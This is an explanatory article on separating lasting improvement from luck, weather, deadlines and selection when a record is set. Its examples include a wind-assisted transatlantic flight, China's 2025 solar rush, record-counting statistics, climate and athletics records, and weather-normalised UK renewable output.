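# How to tell lasting change from luck when a new technology sets a record

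## What can lie behind a record besides lasting change?

A record is a value higher (or lower) than every earlier value in the same series, such as the fastest crossing on an air route, the most solar capacity a country has added in a month, or the best score an AI model has reached on a test. Sometimes a record reflects lasting improvement, but it can also result from unusual weather, an approaching deadline, a faulty measurement, luck, or the practice of publishing only the best of many results. Most methods for telling these causes apart treat an observed value as the sum of several parts, only one of which is lasting.

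On 9 February 2020, for example, a British Airways Boeing 747-400 flew from New York to London Heathrow in 4 hours 56 minutes. Guinness World Records' *Fastest subsonic transatlantic commercial flight* still lists this as the record. It lists the previous best as 5 hours 13 minutes, by a Norwegian Air Boeing 787-9 in January 2018. The average crossing took about 6 hours 13 minutes, according to *British Airways records fastest ever New York-London flight at more than 800mph* (Embury-Dennis, 2020).

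The 747 flew through the air no faster than usual, at about 579 mph. But Storm Ciara had strengthened the jet stream, the high-altitude wind that blows from west to east over the Atlantic, to speeds of up to 260 mph, and the aircraft's speed over the ground peaked at 825 mph. In NPR's *British Airways Sets Record, Crossing The Atlantic In Under 5 Hours*, the airline confirmed the crossing time, and Ian Petchenik of the tracking service Flightradar24 estimated that the wind had added roughly 150 mph. At 579 mph in still air, the 3,451-mile route would take just under six hours, an hour longer than this flight took, even without allowing for climb and descent.

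Two Virgin Atlantic Airbus A350s crossed the same night in 4 hours 57 minutes and 4 hours 59 minutes. The crossing times of an old four-engined design and a much newer twin-engined one were within three minutes of each other, and all were far below the old record. A shared wind would explain that pattern far better than improved engineering would.

### The parts of an observed value

The reasoning about the flight generalises to a simple sum:

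**observed value = trend + effect of temporary conditions + measurement error + chance**

The trend is the path the series would follow without temporary influences and chance. For the New York–London route, it is the time a typical crossing takes with current aircraft and procedures, and nothing about the 2020 flight suggests that this time had changed. Temporary conditions, in this case the storm, are influences that have an identifiable cause and will pass.

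Measurement error was surprisingly large for something as simple as a flight time. Transport Journal's *Gone with the wind* noted that Flightradar24 logged Virgin's faster crossing at 4 hours 57 minutes, while the airline claimed 4 hours 47 minutes. The two may have started or stopped the clock at different points. Ten minutes is small compared with an average of more than six hours, but it is ten times the margin by which British Airways beat Virgin. If Virgin's figure is used, British Airways did not have the fastest flight of the night. The flights in the series are not strictly comparable either, because the Norwegian flight of 2018 landed at Gatwick, not Heathrow.

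Everything else is chance, such as a shortcut from air traffic control or leaving an hour earlier and meeting slightly stronger wind. Chance and measurement error make up noise, the variation around the trend that does not persist. The usual measure of noise is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a reading from the average (strictly, the square root of the average squared distance). If noise follows a bell curve, about two thirds of readings fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two.

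The sum is simpler than reality, because a condition can have a trend of its own. Paul Williams, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Reading, told Embury-Dennis that the eastbound record had fallen three times in five years because the jet stream was getting faster, "not the planes themselves". Williams's earlier study, *Transatlantic flight times and climate change* (2016), fed simulated winds into a flight-routing program. With twice as much carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, winter eastbound crossings under 5 hours 20 minutes became about twice as likely, and so did westbound crossings over 7 hours. Other scientists disagreed. Williams's Reading colleague Keith Shine said in *Jet stream gives New York-London flight a recordbreaking boost* (Finucane, 2020) that his own research showed no systematic change, and that the record time was probably "as good as it can get". Jennifer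 Francis of the Woods Hole Research Center said researchers expected the jet stream to slow down.

That dispute about the wind doesn't change the conclusion about the aircraft. A faster aircraft shortens the trip in both directions, while a stronger jet stream shortens the eastbound trip and lengthens the westbound one. On the night of the record, westbound flights were taking more than two and a half hours longer than eastbound ones.

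People outside the company often cannot do this sort of accounting. *G700 Claims Los Angeles-Farnborough City-Pair Record* (Ryan, 2026) reports Gulfstream's July 2026 announcement that its G700 business jet had flown from Los Angeles to Farnborough, England, 19 minutes faster than Bombardier's rival Global 8000. *У США встановили новий рекорд швидкості польоту літака* (InternetUA, 2026) gives the times as 8 hours 27 minutes and 8 hours 46 minutes over 8,778 kilometres. Bombardier had said that its own flight met unfavourable winds, while Gulfstream published no weather data. The G700 averaged about 1,039 km/h over the ground, which is more than its top speed through the air of about 990 km/h, so it must have had a tailwind. The Global 8000 averaged about 1,001 km/h, slightly below its own top speed of about 1,010 km/h. The record is real but gives almost no guidance on which aircraft is faster.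 Comparing them would require estimating both times under average winds, the kind of correction that analysts call weather normalisation.

### Why the best result flatters

Selection affects which results people see, rather than adding a fifth term to the sum. People notice a record because it is the highest value (or, for a flight time, the lowest), and the temporary and chance parts of such an extreme value have usually contributed to it.

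If twenty flights have the same expected time, and their times vary by chance with a standard deviation of ten minutes, the fastest will on average beat the group's mean by about 19 minutes. Anyone who saw only that flight and thought it typical would wrongly credit the aircraft or the crew with those 19 minutes. If the flight is repeated, most of the advantage will disappear, an effect known as regression to the mean.

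The size of this bias depends on how many results the record was picked from, which readers often do not know. They can count the flights on a public schedule that produced a record crossing time, but not the attempts a company made in private before announcing its best one.

### Outlier, level shift and slope change

A record that stands out from its trend may reflect an outlier, a level shift or a slope change. An outlier is a single unusual value, after which the series returns to its old path. A level shift is a single jump that lasts, after which the series grows at its old rate from a higher base. A slope change is a lasting change in the growth rate.

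A hypothetical monthly series has been rising by 2 a month and stood at 108 in month 5. At that rate it would reach 110 in month 6, but it reaches 118, a record by a wide margin.

| | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 (record) | Month 7 | Month 8 | Month 9 | Month 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 106 | 108 | **118** | 112 | 114 | 116 | 118 |
| Level shift | 106 | 108 | **118** | 120 | 122 | 124 | 126 |
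| Slope change | 106 | 108 | **118** | 128 | 138 | 148 | 158 |

The three rows are identical through month 6, so no analysis of those numbers alone can tell them apart. They differ by month 7, and by month 10 the gap between the lowest and the highest is 40, five times the size of the original surprise. In the outlier row, the old trend reaches 118 again in month 10, so ordinary improvement alone would set a new record in month 11.

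The statisticians Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, showed that for a wide class of time-series models it is "impossible to empirically distinguish" the type of an event that occurs at the last point of a series. In their scheme, an event adds an amount ω to the series when it occurs, and ω × δᵏ after k more periods. If δ is 0, the effect is gone by the next reading and the event was an outlier. If δ is 1, the effect never fades and the event was a level shift. Values in between describe a temporary change that fades gradually; Chen and Liu suggest 0.7. When the event occurs, k is 0, so the effect is ω whatever the value of δ, and the estimates for the different types are the same. A slope change doesn't fit the formula, but it can't be distinguished at the last point either, because it adds ω first, then 2ω, then 3ω.

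Epidemiologists, who often have to judge whether a new health policy worked, put both kinds of lasting change into a single equation. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, presented it in a tutorial, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues' corrigendum (2020) replaced the original formula because it could mislead readers about what the estimates meant. The corrected version is

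Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

where T is time, T₀ is the date of the change, and X switches from 0 to 1 at that date. The old path is β₀ + β₁T. The level shift is β₂ and the slope change is β₃. One reading after the change supplies one equation for two unknowns. More readings are necessary, and structural break tests, the formal way of checking whether a level or slope has changed, need them too.

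Someone who must judge a record on the day it is set can still use knowledge from outside the series. In March 2020, shortly before the first pandemic figures arrived, Eurostat's *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* (2020) told Europe's statistical offices to model the shock at least as an outlier and reclassify it once more data came in. This default is cautious, but it assumes that the trend has not moved. Eurostat therefore let offices model a level shift immediately if they expected a lasting effect, and it preferred combining statistical criteria with economic information to relying on automatic detection alone.

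Real series are also noisier than the table. Suppose the noise in the invented series has a standard deviation of 3. The record month was 8 above trend. If we take the old trend as known, the part of that surprise that is not noise has a 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data at that level) of about 2 to 14. Noise alone is then an unlikely explanation, but the interval does not show whether the extra 8 will still be there in month 7. The calculation also assumes that the month was chosen in advance, so it overstates the evidence against noise if someone picked month 6 out of a long series because it was the highest.

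### When growth is exponential

Many technology series grow by a percentage, not a fixed amount. Their growth is naturally measured by doubling time, which is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. Analysts usually plot such series on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. On this scale, steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, a level shift as a step up to a parallel line, and a slope change as a bend.

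A one-off jump can take a long time to distinguish from a lasting increase in the growth rate, though their effects eventually differ widely. Suppose a quantity doubles every 12 months, so that it grows eightfold in three years. If it jumped by 50% at the start and then grew at the same rate as before, it would grow twelvefold and stay about seven months ahead of the original trend. If its doubling time instead fell to eight months, it would grow nearly 23-fold. But after one year the jump would still have produced the higher value, at 3 times the starting value against 2.8, and the faster growth would overtake it only after about 14 months. A forecaster who confuses the two may therefore match the data well for a year before the error becomes plain.

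### Lucky, or real but temporary

SAS's *Outlier Detection*, the manual for a widely used statistics package, lists two causes of outliers: an error in recording the data, or a temporary shock to the process that generates the series. If luck or a recording error produced a high value, there was no matching gain. A temporary shock can produce a real gain that lasts only as long as the shock.

China installed 93 gigawatts of solar panels in May 2025, well above the previous monthly record of 71 gigawatts from December 2024, according to IENE's *China Solar Additions Surge to Record in May Ahead of Deadline*. The May total was more than any other country had installed in all of 2024. In June, China's installations fell 85%, to 14 gigawatts.

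The count was correct, and chance had little to do with it. Bloomberg's *China’s June Solar Installations Plummet as New Rules Take Hold* (2025) explained that from 1 June new projects lost the price protections that had all but guaranteed a profit, so developers hurried to finish before then. Wind installations faced the same deadline and fell from 26 gigawatts to 5 in the same month. As with the three airliners, two different technologies moving together point to a shared cause.

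The rush also moved purchases forward from later months. China added 198 gigawatts in the first five months of 2025, close to 40 a month. The total for the year was 315 gigawatts, according to Patel (2026) in *Chart*, an analysis for the climate website Carbon Brief, which leaves fewer than 17 a month for the other seven. A reading inflated by early purchases gives reason to expect the next one to fall below trend, whereas a reading that was merely lucky does not.

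Whether the change lasted also depends on the series examined. May 2025 was an outlier in monthly installations but much closer to a level shift in total installed capacity, because the panels stayed in place when the tariff ended.

Temporary gains can be harder to recognise than this one because they may last long enough to look permanent. If a subsidy had lifted the invented series by 8 for three months and then lapsed, months 6 to 10 would have read 118, 120, 122, 116, 118. The first three months match the level shift in the table, so a test applied in month 8 could not have told the two apart. The subsidy's end date, which is found in the policy rather than the data, would have shown in advance that the gain was temporary.

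Low figures after a record need the same care. China added only 10 gigawatts of solar in April 2026, 79% less than a year earlier, and some reports blamed falling demand. David Fishman of the Lantau Group, an energy consultancy, called that a "major oversimplification" because developers and banks were still working out how to finance projects without guaranteed revenue. He thought solar additions might reach 120 gigawatts in 2026, while the industry's association forecast 180 to 240. The forecasts differ so widely because the trend after a rule change is hard to judge from the months around it.

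## How often would records fall anyway?

Some records fall by luck, and many more fall when a series keeps growing at its old pace. A record is evidence of something new only if it comes sooner, or by a wider margin, than luck or steady growth would normally produce. Mathematicians have worked out how often to expect records in both cases, and researchers have compared those predictions with decades of temperature readings and athletics results.

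### Records without a trend

Suppose a series of 30 yearly values has no trend. Each value is independent of the others, and all come from the same distribution, so any given value is as likely in one year as in another. The highest value is then equally likely to fall in any of the 30 years, and the chance that the latest year is a record is 1/30. In general, the nth value is a record with probability 1/n. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, call this reasoning the "stick-shuffling argument", because it amounts to shuffling sticks of different lengths and asking whether the longest ends up last.

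The rule holds whatever the shape of the distribution, from a bell curve to one with wild extremes, provided that ties are rare. The shape does affect the size of records, so two trendless series can set them equally often but by very different margins.

Adding up the yearly chances gives the expected number of records in n years:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

Counting the first value as a record, the expected number of records in a trendless series of n years is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. This sum is close to ln n + 0.577 and grows very slowly, from about 4 in 30 years to 5.2 in 100 and 7.5 in 1,000. Whether one year sets a record doesn't affect the chance that a later year will, so the standard deviation is easy to calculate. It is about 1.5 for 30 years, so two records or six would not be unusual.

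Records are common when a series is short, as it is for a new technology. With five yearly values, the latest has a one-in-five chance of being the highest even if nothing is improving. A long-standing record doesn't show that a series has reached its ceiling. After n years without any underlying improvement, the chance that the record stands for another n is exactly one half, because the highest of 2n values is as likely to be in the first half as in the second.

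### Records in a growing series

Most technology series do have a trend. The usual way to allow for it is the linear drift model, which Ballerini and Resnick introduced in the 1980s to study sports records in improving populations. It adds a constant step to each value:

Xₙ = Yₙ + cn

Here Yₙ is trendless noise and c, the drift, is the growth per period. If c is positive, the chance of a record approaches a positive constant as the series gets longer, rather than falling towards zero as it does without drift.

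This happens because the older a value is, the less likely it is to beat the newest one. Last year's value can stop this year's from being a record only if last year was luckier by more than c. A year a decade ago must have been luckier by more than 10c, and one fifty years ago by more than 50c. A longer history adds more values, but almost none of the old ones can still beat the newest, so whether it sets a record depends mostly on the last few.

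Noise with very heavy tails is an exception, because a single freak value can be so large that growth takes a very long time to catch up with it. Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues (2020) show in *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model* that the record rate still falls to zero if the upper side of the noise has no finite average. They also prove that a series with ordinary noise and a downward drift will set only a finite number of record highs, however long it runs.

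For bell-curve noise and a drift that is small compared with it, Franke and colleagues derived an approximation:

Pₙ ≈ 1/n + (c/σ) × (2√π/e²) × √ln(n²/8π)

Pₙ is the chance that the nth value is a record, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The first term is the chance of a record without any trend, and the second is the extra chance due to growth. The second term depends on the ratio of growth to noise, so halving the noise raises the chance of a record as much as doubling the growth. In year 30 this term equals 0.91 × c/σ, so growth of one hundredth of a standard deviation a year would raise the chance of a record from 3.3% to 4.2%. The approximation is slightly low, since an exact calculation of the same term gives 1.02 × c/σ. It also breaks down once the accumulated growth, n × c, is about as large as σ.

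Fast-growing technologies are far outside that range. Suppose a quantity grows by 8% a year and its noise has a standard deviation of 5%. If we treat both as percentage points for simplicity, the change from one year to the next averages 8 points. Its standard deviation is 5 × √2, or about 7.1 points, because both years contribute noise. A bell curve with that average and spread is above zero about 87% of the time, so a year has that chance of beating the one before. Requiring it to beat every earlier year lowers the chance by only about half a percentage point.

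We therefore learn almost nothing from another record in such a series, and a year without one would be more surprising. Even long runs of records are common. Without a trend, ten values would arrive in ascending order about once in 3.6 million tries, but with this growth and noise it happens about a quarter of the time. An unbroken run of records is very strong evidence of growth, but little evidence of whether growth has changed.

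The margin over the expected value carries most of the information about a change. Suppose the old trend line is known and the question is whether growth this year was 12 points instead of 8. Faster growth would raise the chance of beating last year from 87% to 96%, so a record alone multiplies the odds in favour of faster growth by only 1.1. A value 10 points above the old trend line would multiply them by 3.6. A value exactly on the line would probably also be a record, but would multiply the odds by 0.73, making faster growth less likely than before.

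### What temperature counts show

Daily temperatures are a good test of this theory because there are many long series and the trend is small compared with the noise. In *Record-breaking temperatures reveal a warming climate*, Wergen and Krug (2010) used daily maximum temperatures from 187 European stations between 1976 and 2005. They treated each calendar day at each station as a separate series, so 1 July in one year was compared only with 1 July in other years. Readings a year apart are almost independent, as the 1/n rule requires.

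In a stable climate, each series would average 3.98 record highs over the 30 years. The observed series averaged 4.24 highs and only 3.66 lows. When Wergen and Krug ran the data backwards, so that warming became cooling, the average number of highs fell to 3.71. The average temperature had risen each year by 0.047°C, or about 0.014 of the standard deviation of 3.4°C. At that ratio, the small-drift formula predicts about 17 record highs per station in 2005, compared with 12 in a stable climate, so warming accounted for about 5 of the 17.

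Assuming a constant drift underestimates the number of records in their longer set, 43 stations with a century of data. In 2005 these stations recorded new highs about twice as often as they would have in a stable climate. Warming at the century's average rate would have produced an increase of only 40%. The actual increase was larger because much of the warming had come in the last two decades.

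American data required a correction for rounding. Stations recorded temperatures in whole degrees Fahrenheit, so a new high often tied the old one and did not count as a record. Wergen and Krug calculated that ties reduce the number of record highs expected over 30 years in a stable climate from 3.98 to 3.75. The 207 American stations averaged 3.86, so record highs were more common than in a stable climate. Without the correction, they would have seemed rarer.

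Comparing record highs with record lows avoids part of this problem, since in a stable climate both should occur equally often, however long the series is. UCAR, the university consortium that runs a leading American climate research centre, reported 291,237 daily record highs and 142,420 record lows in the US from January 2000 to September 2009, about two to one (*291,237 record highs*, 2010). In *Relative increase of record high maximum temperatures*, Meehl, Tebaldi and colleagues (2009) found that record highs and lows had both declined in proportion to 1/n earlier in the twentieth century, but that highs had declined more slowly than lows since the late 1970s.

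Averaging removes some of the noise, which makes a trend easier to see. Wergen, Hense and Krug (2012), in *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures*, analysed monthly averages from 1,217 American stations between 1960 and 2010. These averages had a standard deviation of 1.9°C, compared with about 5°C for daily readings. After 2000, record highs were 1.52 times as common as in a stable climate and record lows 0.48 times as common. The linear drift model had predicted 1.44 and 0.50.

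Coumou, Robinson and Rahmstorf (2013), in *Global increase in record-breaking monthly-mean temperatures*, found five times as many monthly heat records worldwide as would be expected without long-term warming. On average, only one in five would have occurred anyway, so they put the chance that a new record is due to climate change at 80%. The equivalent figure for the European daily records of 2005 is about 30%. A "hottest on record" headline can therefore be weak or strong evidence of a trend, depending on how noisy the series is.

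Counting records is a weak test for a trend in a single series. The count depends only on the order of the values, not on how far apart they are. Gouet and colleagues examined the average daily maximum temperature each July in Zaragoza, Spain, from 1951 to 2019. These 69 values include 7 records. Without a trend, the expected number is 4.8 with a standard deviation of 1.8, so 7 is unremarkable. Yet a straight line fitted to the same data rises by 0.048°C a year, and a standard test clearly rejects the hypothesis of no trend.

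### Were athletes getting better?

Athletics records can only improve, so a new record doesn't by itself show that athletes are improving. In *Trends and random fluctuations in athletics*, Gembris, Taylor and Suter (2002) estimated how good the best results would have been without any progress, using results from 22 men's disciplines at the German championships. They described the method more fully in *Evolution of Athletic Records* (2007).

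For each discipline, the average and standard deviation were calculated from the winning results of 1973–1984. If nothing changed, the best result of the next 12 years would be expected to beat that average by about 1.63 standard deviations, because it is the best of 12. In the 100 metres, the average was 10.35 seconds, the forecast for the best of 1985–1996 was 10.15, and the actual best was 10.16. The average for the later period was again 10.35, so a time almost two tenths of a second faster than the average required no progress.

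Athletes clearly beat the forecasts in only four disciplines: the discus, the 110 metres hurdles, and the 20 and 50 kilometre walks. In the hurdles, the forecast was 13.58 seconds and the actual best was 13.05. Gembris and colleagues concluded that a new record is "not noteworthy just because it is a new record" and that its margin must be assessed.

Even some of those four gains may have come at least partly from a change in who was eligible to compete, rather than from athletes improving. Germany reunified in 1990, and former East German athletes dominated both walks in the championships that followed. The leading discus thrower, Lars Riedel, had also competed for East Germany.

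But the method can miss real progress. When Gembris and colleagues compared average results in the two periods, ten disciplines rather than four had improved, by a fairly lenient statistical standard. As in Zaragoza, using all the values revealed changes that the extremes alone did not. Luck could explain the best performances in 18 disciplines, but this doesn't show that those disciplines had stood still.

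World bests changed more. Gembris and colleagues used results from 1980–1989 to forecast the best result of 1990–1999 in each of 19 disciplines. In 11 of them, the actual best was more than two standard deviations from the forecast. Nine were better than forecast, while the discus and hammer were worse. Training, wider participation and doping could each have contributed to the improvements, but the statistics cannot distinguish their effects.

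### Watching many series at once

People who follow a technology usually watch more than one data series. A power grid has output figures by hour, day, month, region and fuel, and its wind and solar records also depend on the weather. An AI model may have scores on dozens of benchmarks. The more series there are, the more likely it is that at least one will set a record by chance.

In a trendless series of n values, the latest has a 1/n chance of being a record, so the chance that none of 20 such independent series sets a record in the latest period is (1 − 1/n)²⁰. With 30 years of data, each series has a 3.3% chance of a record in the latest year, but the chance of at least one record among the 20 is 1 − (29/30)²⁰, or 49%.

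| Values in each series | Chance of a record in one series | At least one among 20 | At least one among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 49% | 97% |
| 100 | 1% | 18% | 63% |

If record lows are also newsworthy, the chance that the latest value is a record in at least one of 20 series with 30 values each rises from 49% to 75%. A fair assessor would therefore choose the series in advance or report how many they had checked.

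These figures hold only if the series are independent, and related series seldom are. Roanoke, Virginia, has kept weather records since 1934. *"Weather" Records* (Schmittmann and Zia, 1999) reports that over nine days in late 1998 the city broke its record high for the date five times and tied it once. If each day had had an independent 1 in 65 chance of a record, the chance of five or more in nine days would have been about one in ten million. But the days were not independent, because a single spell of mild weather affected all of them.

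When series depend on each other, the expected number of records stays the same, but the records cluster. If 20 series moved in perfect step, either all of them would set a record together, with probability 1/n, or none would. With 30 values in each series, the chance of at least one record would then be 3.3%, compared with 49% if the series were independent. Real collections of series fall between these two cases.

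Dependence also reduces how much evidence a large dataset contains. Wergen and Krug had about 68,000 European series for 1976–2005, but nearby stations and neighbouring days have similar weather, so they estimated that the data were equivalent to only 400–500 independent series. With 450, the excess of record highs over the expected number is about three and a half times its standard error (the typical sampling error of an average), which is still strong evidence of warming. Treating all 68,000 as independent would have inflated that multiple to more than 40.

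Independence can also fail within a single series. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random step up or down, roughly like a share price. Wergen, Franke and Krug (2011), in *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables with a linear trend*, note that after a record in such a series, the next value has a one-half chance of being another record. The overall chance of a record at step n is about 1/√(πn), which is 10% at step 30, three times what the 1/n rule gives. A series in which each value builds on the last can therefore produce a run of records without any underlying trend. Cumulative totals are a more extreme case, since every new download sets a record for total downloads.

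The 1/n rule also assumes the same number of attempts in each period. If attempts are equally good on average, the chance that the latest year contains the record is that year's share of all attempts so far. When the number of attempts doubles every year, the latest year accounts for about half of them, so the chance of a record stays near one half even if the typical attempt doesn't improve. The best of several attempts looks better than it should for the same reason. A count of records is also useless if the series includes only AI models that set a record on release, because every point is then a record.

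## How much of a record is the weather?

Weather affects the output of wind turbines and solar panels much as a tailwind affects the time of a flight. A record for renewable electricity may come from new equipment, which will still be there next year, or from unusually sunny or windy weather, which may not be. Correcting for the weather, known as weather normalisation, can separate these causes. A fair comparison of the two business jets would need the same kind of correction. The same reasoning applies to any result achieved in favourable conditions, including an AI model's score on a generously run test, but energy has some of the best data.

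### Britain's record year

The calculation starts from an identity:

**output = capacity × hours × load factor**

A fleet's capacity is the most it can produce at any moment. Its load factor is its actual output divided by what it would produce at full capacity all the time. One gigawatt (GW) of solar panels with a load factor of 10% produces 1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 = 876 gigawatt-hours a year, or about 0.9 terawatt-hours (TWh).

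In 2025 the UK's renewable output reached a record 153.0 TWh, 5.9% more than in 2024, according to DESNZ's *Chapter 6* (2026), the renewables chapter of the British energy department's annual digest. The year was also the sunniest since the national series began in 1910. The Met Office's *2025 is double record breaker* reports 1,648.5 hours of sunshine, 61.4 more than the previous record. But wind speeds were slightly lower than in 2024. The table shows how differently the main technologies fared. Its 2024 outputs are calculated from the 2025 figures and the published growth rates.

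| | Output 2024 | Output 2025 | Load factor 2024 | Load factor 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 15.0 TWh | 20.1 TWh | 9.2% | 11.1% |
| Onshore wind | 34.8 TWh | 34.4 TWh | 25.0% | 24.1% |
| Offshore wind | 48.8 TWh | 52.0 TWh | about 36.4% | 36.4% |

Solar output grew by 34%. Dividing each year's output by its hours and load factor gives an average capacity of about 18.6 GW in 2024 and 20.7 GW in 2025. The growth of 5.1 TWh then has three parts:

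- 2.1 GW of extra capacity at the old load factor: 1.7 TWh
- a load factor 1.9 points higher on the old capacity: 3.1 TWh
- the higher load factor on the extra capacity: 0.3 TWh

The last part comes from both causes together. If we split it equally between them, the higher load factor accounts for 64% of the growth and new panels for 36%.

This split compares 2025 with 2024, the dullest year in DESNZ's series, which starts in 2001, rather than with an average year. The Met Office's *Climate extremes are becoming the new ‘normal’ for the UK* put sunshine in 2025 at 117% of the 1991–2020 average, which makes that average about 1,406 hours. Electric Insights' *A record year for renewable energy production* reported over 360 more hours in 2025 than in 2024, so 2024 had roughly 1,285. A straight line between the two years gives a load factor of about 9.8% in average sunshine, though an estimate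 from only two points is just a rough guide.

At 9.8%, the panels of 2025 would have produced about 17.8 TWh, so exceptional sunshine added some 2.3 TWh, or 13%. Solar would have set a record without it, because the previous record was close to 15 TWh. Output would still have grown by about 19% from 2024, which was a dull year. With average sunshine in both years, it would have grown by about 11%, in line with capacity. A forecaster who projected growth of 34% a year would have been treating the change from a very dull year to a very bright one as part of the trend.

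The weather in 2025 was unfavourable for wind power. With the load factor of 2024, the onshore turbines of 2025 would have produced about 35.7 TWh, beating the 2022 record of 35.1 TWh. Instead, output fell slightly. *UK and Ireland windiness 2025*, by the engineering consultancy DNV, put its index of British wind speeds at 97.8% of the 1996–2024 average. DNV estimates that a 2% drop in wind speed reduces energy output by 3–4%. The energy in moving air rises with the cube of its speed, so a 2% drop in speed removes about 6% of the energy, but turbines lose less than that because they spend part of the time at maximum output, where slightly less wind makes no difference.

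By DNV's ratio, average winds would have added 3 to 4 TWh to the year's wind output, more than the 2.3 TWh that average sunshine would have removed from solar. So although it was the sunniest year on record, the weather did not inflate the record for renewables as a whole, and may have reduced it.

Early figures would have supported a slightly different account. In January 2026, Evans and Nam (2026), in *UK renewables enjoy record year in 2025*, estimated that solar output had grown by 31%. The official estimate was 37% in April and 34% by the summer. The estimate for onshore wind went from a 0.9% rise in the April edition of DESNZ's *Energy Trends* (2026) to a 1.1% fall in the later digest. Revisions can be as large as the effect of weather when that effect is only a few per cent.

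### A record quarter after a calm one

British wind farms generated 29.3 TWh in the first quarter of 2026, a quarterly record and 30% more than a year earlier, according to the June edition of DESNZ's *Energy Trends* (2026). New capacity explains little of the increase. The UK added 3.4 GW of renewable capacity over the year, of which 2.4 GW was solar, so wind capacity rose by at most 1 GW, or 3% of a fleet of about 33 GW.

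The rest came from a higher load factor, mainly because the earlier quarter was so poor. DNV's index for January to March 2025 was 88.1% of normal for the season, and a subsea cable fault also held back offshore output. If DNV's ratio still holds for a shortfall this large, average winds would have raised output in that quarter from 22.5 TWh to between 27 and 30 TWh. With 3% more capacity, the fleet would have produced roughly 28 to 30 TWh in an average first quarter of 2026, and the record falls within that range. Most of the 30% growth was therefore a return to normal, and the record output was a fair guide to what the fleet could do, though the growth rate was not.

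The weather had the opposite effect on solar in the same three months. Solar capacity was 12% higher than a year earlier, but there was less sunshine, and output rose by only 1.8%. Anyone judging by output growth alone would have concluded that wind was surging and solar had stalled, even though solar capacity was growing about four times as fast as wind capacity.

### Averaging past years

The simplest way to normalise is to replace this year's load factor with an average of several years. EU law does this when it measures progress towards renewable energy targets, so that a country does not miss its target because of a drought or meet it because of a gale. The formulas are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/2001 ANNEX II* (2018). For hydropower, normalised output in year N is

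Q_N(norm) = C_N × [Q_N/C_N + Q_(N−1)/C_(N−1) + ... + Q_(N−14)/C_(N−14)] / 15

where Q is a year's output in gigawatt-hours and C is capacity in megawatts at the end of the year. Both exclude pumped storage, which uses electricity to push water uphill and release it later. The formula takes output per megawatt in each of 15 years, averages the 15 results and multiplies by current capacity.

Suppose a country has 5,000 megawatts of hydropower. Each megawatt produced 2.0 gigawatt-hours a year for 14 years, then 2.6 in a very wet year. Actual output in the wet year is 13,000 gigawatt-hours. The 15-year average per megawatt is (14 × 2.0 + 2.6) / 15 = 2.04, so normalised output is 10,200 gigawatt-hours.

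For wind the formula is

Q_N(norm) = (C_N + C_(N−1))/2 × [Q_N + ... + Q_(N−n)] / [(C_N + C_(N−1))/2 + ... + (C_(N−n) + C_(N−n−1))/2]

Here n is 4, so the formula covers five years, or fewer if a country has less data. Onshore and offshore wind have separate calculations. Wind fleets grow faster than hydropower, so the formula uses the average of capacity at the start and end of each year. Otherwise turbines that opened in December would count as though they had run since January.

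A worked example uses a fleet that grows by 2 GW a year, from 10 GW just before the first year to 20 GW at the end of the fifth:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average capacity (GW) | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 75 |
| Output (TWh) | 22 | 28 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 156 |

Over the five years the fleet produced 156 / 75 = 2.08 TWh per gigawatt. Normalised output in year 5 is 19 × 2.08, or 39.5 TWh, compared with an actual 43 TWh. But year 5 is part of the average, and it has the largest weight because the fleet is growing. An average of only the first four years would give 38.3 TWh. The rule therefore leaves about a quarter of a windy year's excess in the result, compared with a fifteenth in the hydropower example.

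*Normalised electricity generation* (2020), from the Dutch statistics office CBS, explains that the directive leaves solar output unadjusted even though it depends partly on the weather. CBS itself estimates solar output by multiplying capacity by a standard yield and a factor for the year's sunshine. For a year like Britain's 2025, the EU's method would count the sunshine in full in the solar figures but remove most of the effect of light winds from the wind figures.

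### Regression on temperature

Averaging suits power plants, but demand depends on the weather as well, and households have no load factor. Analysts usually relate demand to temperature instead, often through degree days. With a base of 15.5°C, a day that averages 10.5°C adds 5 heating degree days and a day at 18°C adds none. Cooling degree days count warmth above a base in the same way. The analyst then fits an equation to several years of data:

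demand = a + b × heating degree days + c × cooling degree days + d × time + error

The coefficient b is the extra demand for each heating degree day. To normalise a month, the analyst multiplies b by actual minus normal heating degree days and subtracts the result from actual demand, then does the same with c for cooling. If b is 0.05 TWh, and demand was 40 TWh in a mild month with 250 heating degree days rather than the usual 300, demand in normal weather would have been 40 + 50 × 0.05 = 42.5 TWh. Climate scientists use similar regressions to remove the effect of El Niño, a recurring warm phase of the Pacific, from global temperatures.

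Adjusting for the weather can change the size of a rise or fall in energy use. In the first quarter of 2026, which was warmer than a year earlier, British households' energy use rose by 1.6%. It rose by 7.7% on DESNZ's seasonally and temperature-adjusted figures, which take the 1991–2020 average as normal. Degree days matter more than the annual average temperature. The UK had its warmest year on record in 2025, but heating degree days were similar to those of 2024, since a hot July saves no heating. Energy use fell by 0.1% in 2025, or by 0.5% after adjustment.

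Regression also works for supply. DESNZ's *Feed in Tariff load factor analysis 2024 25* plotted the load factor of small subsidised solar installations against average daily sunshine for nine years. Sunshine accounted for 68% of the variation between years (an R² of 0.68). That is a strong relationship for such a simple measure, but it leaves almost a third of the variation unexplained, and nine points give only a rough estimate of the line. The line is least reliable for a record year of sunshine, because few or none of the years used to fit it were as sunny.

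### Rerunning past weather

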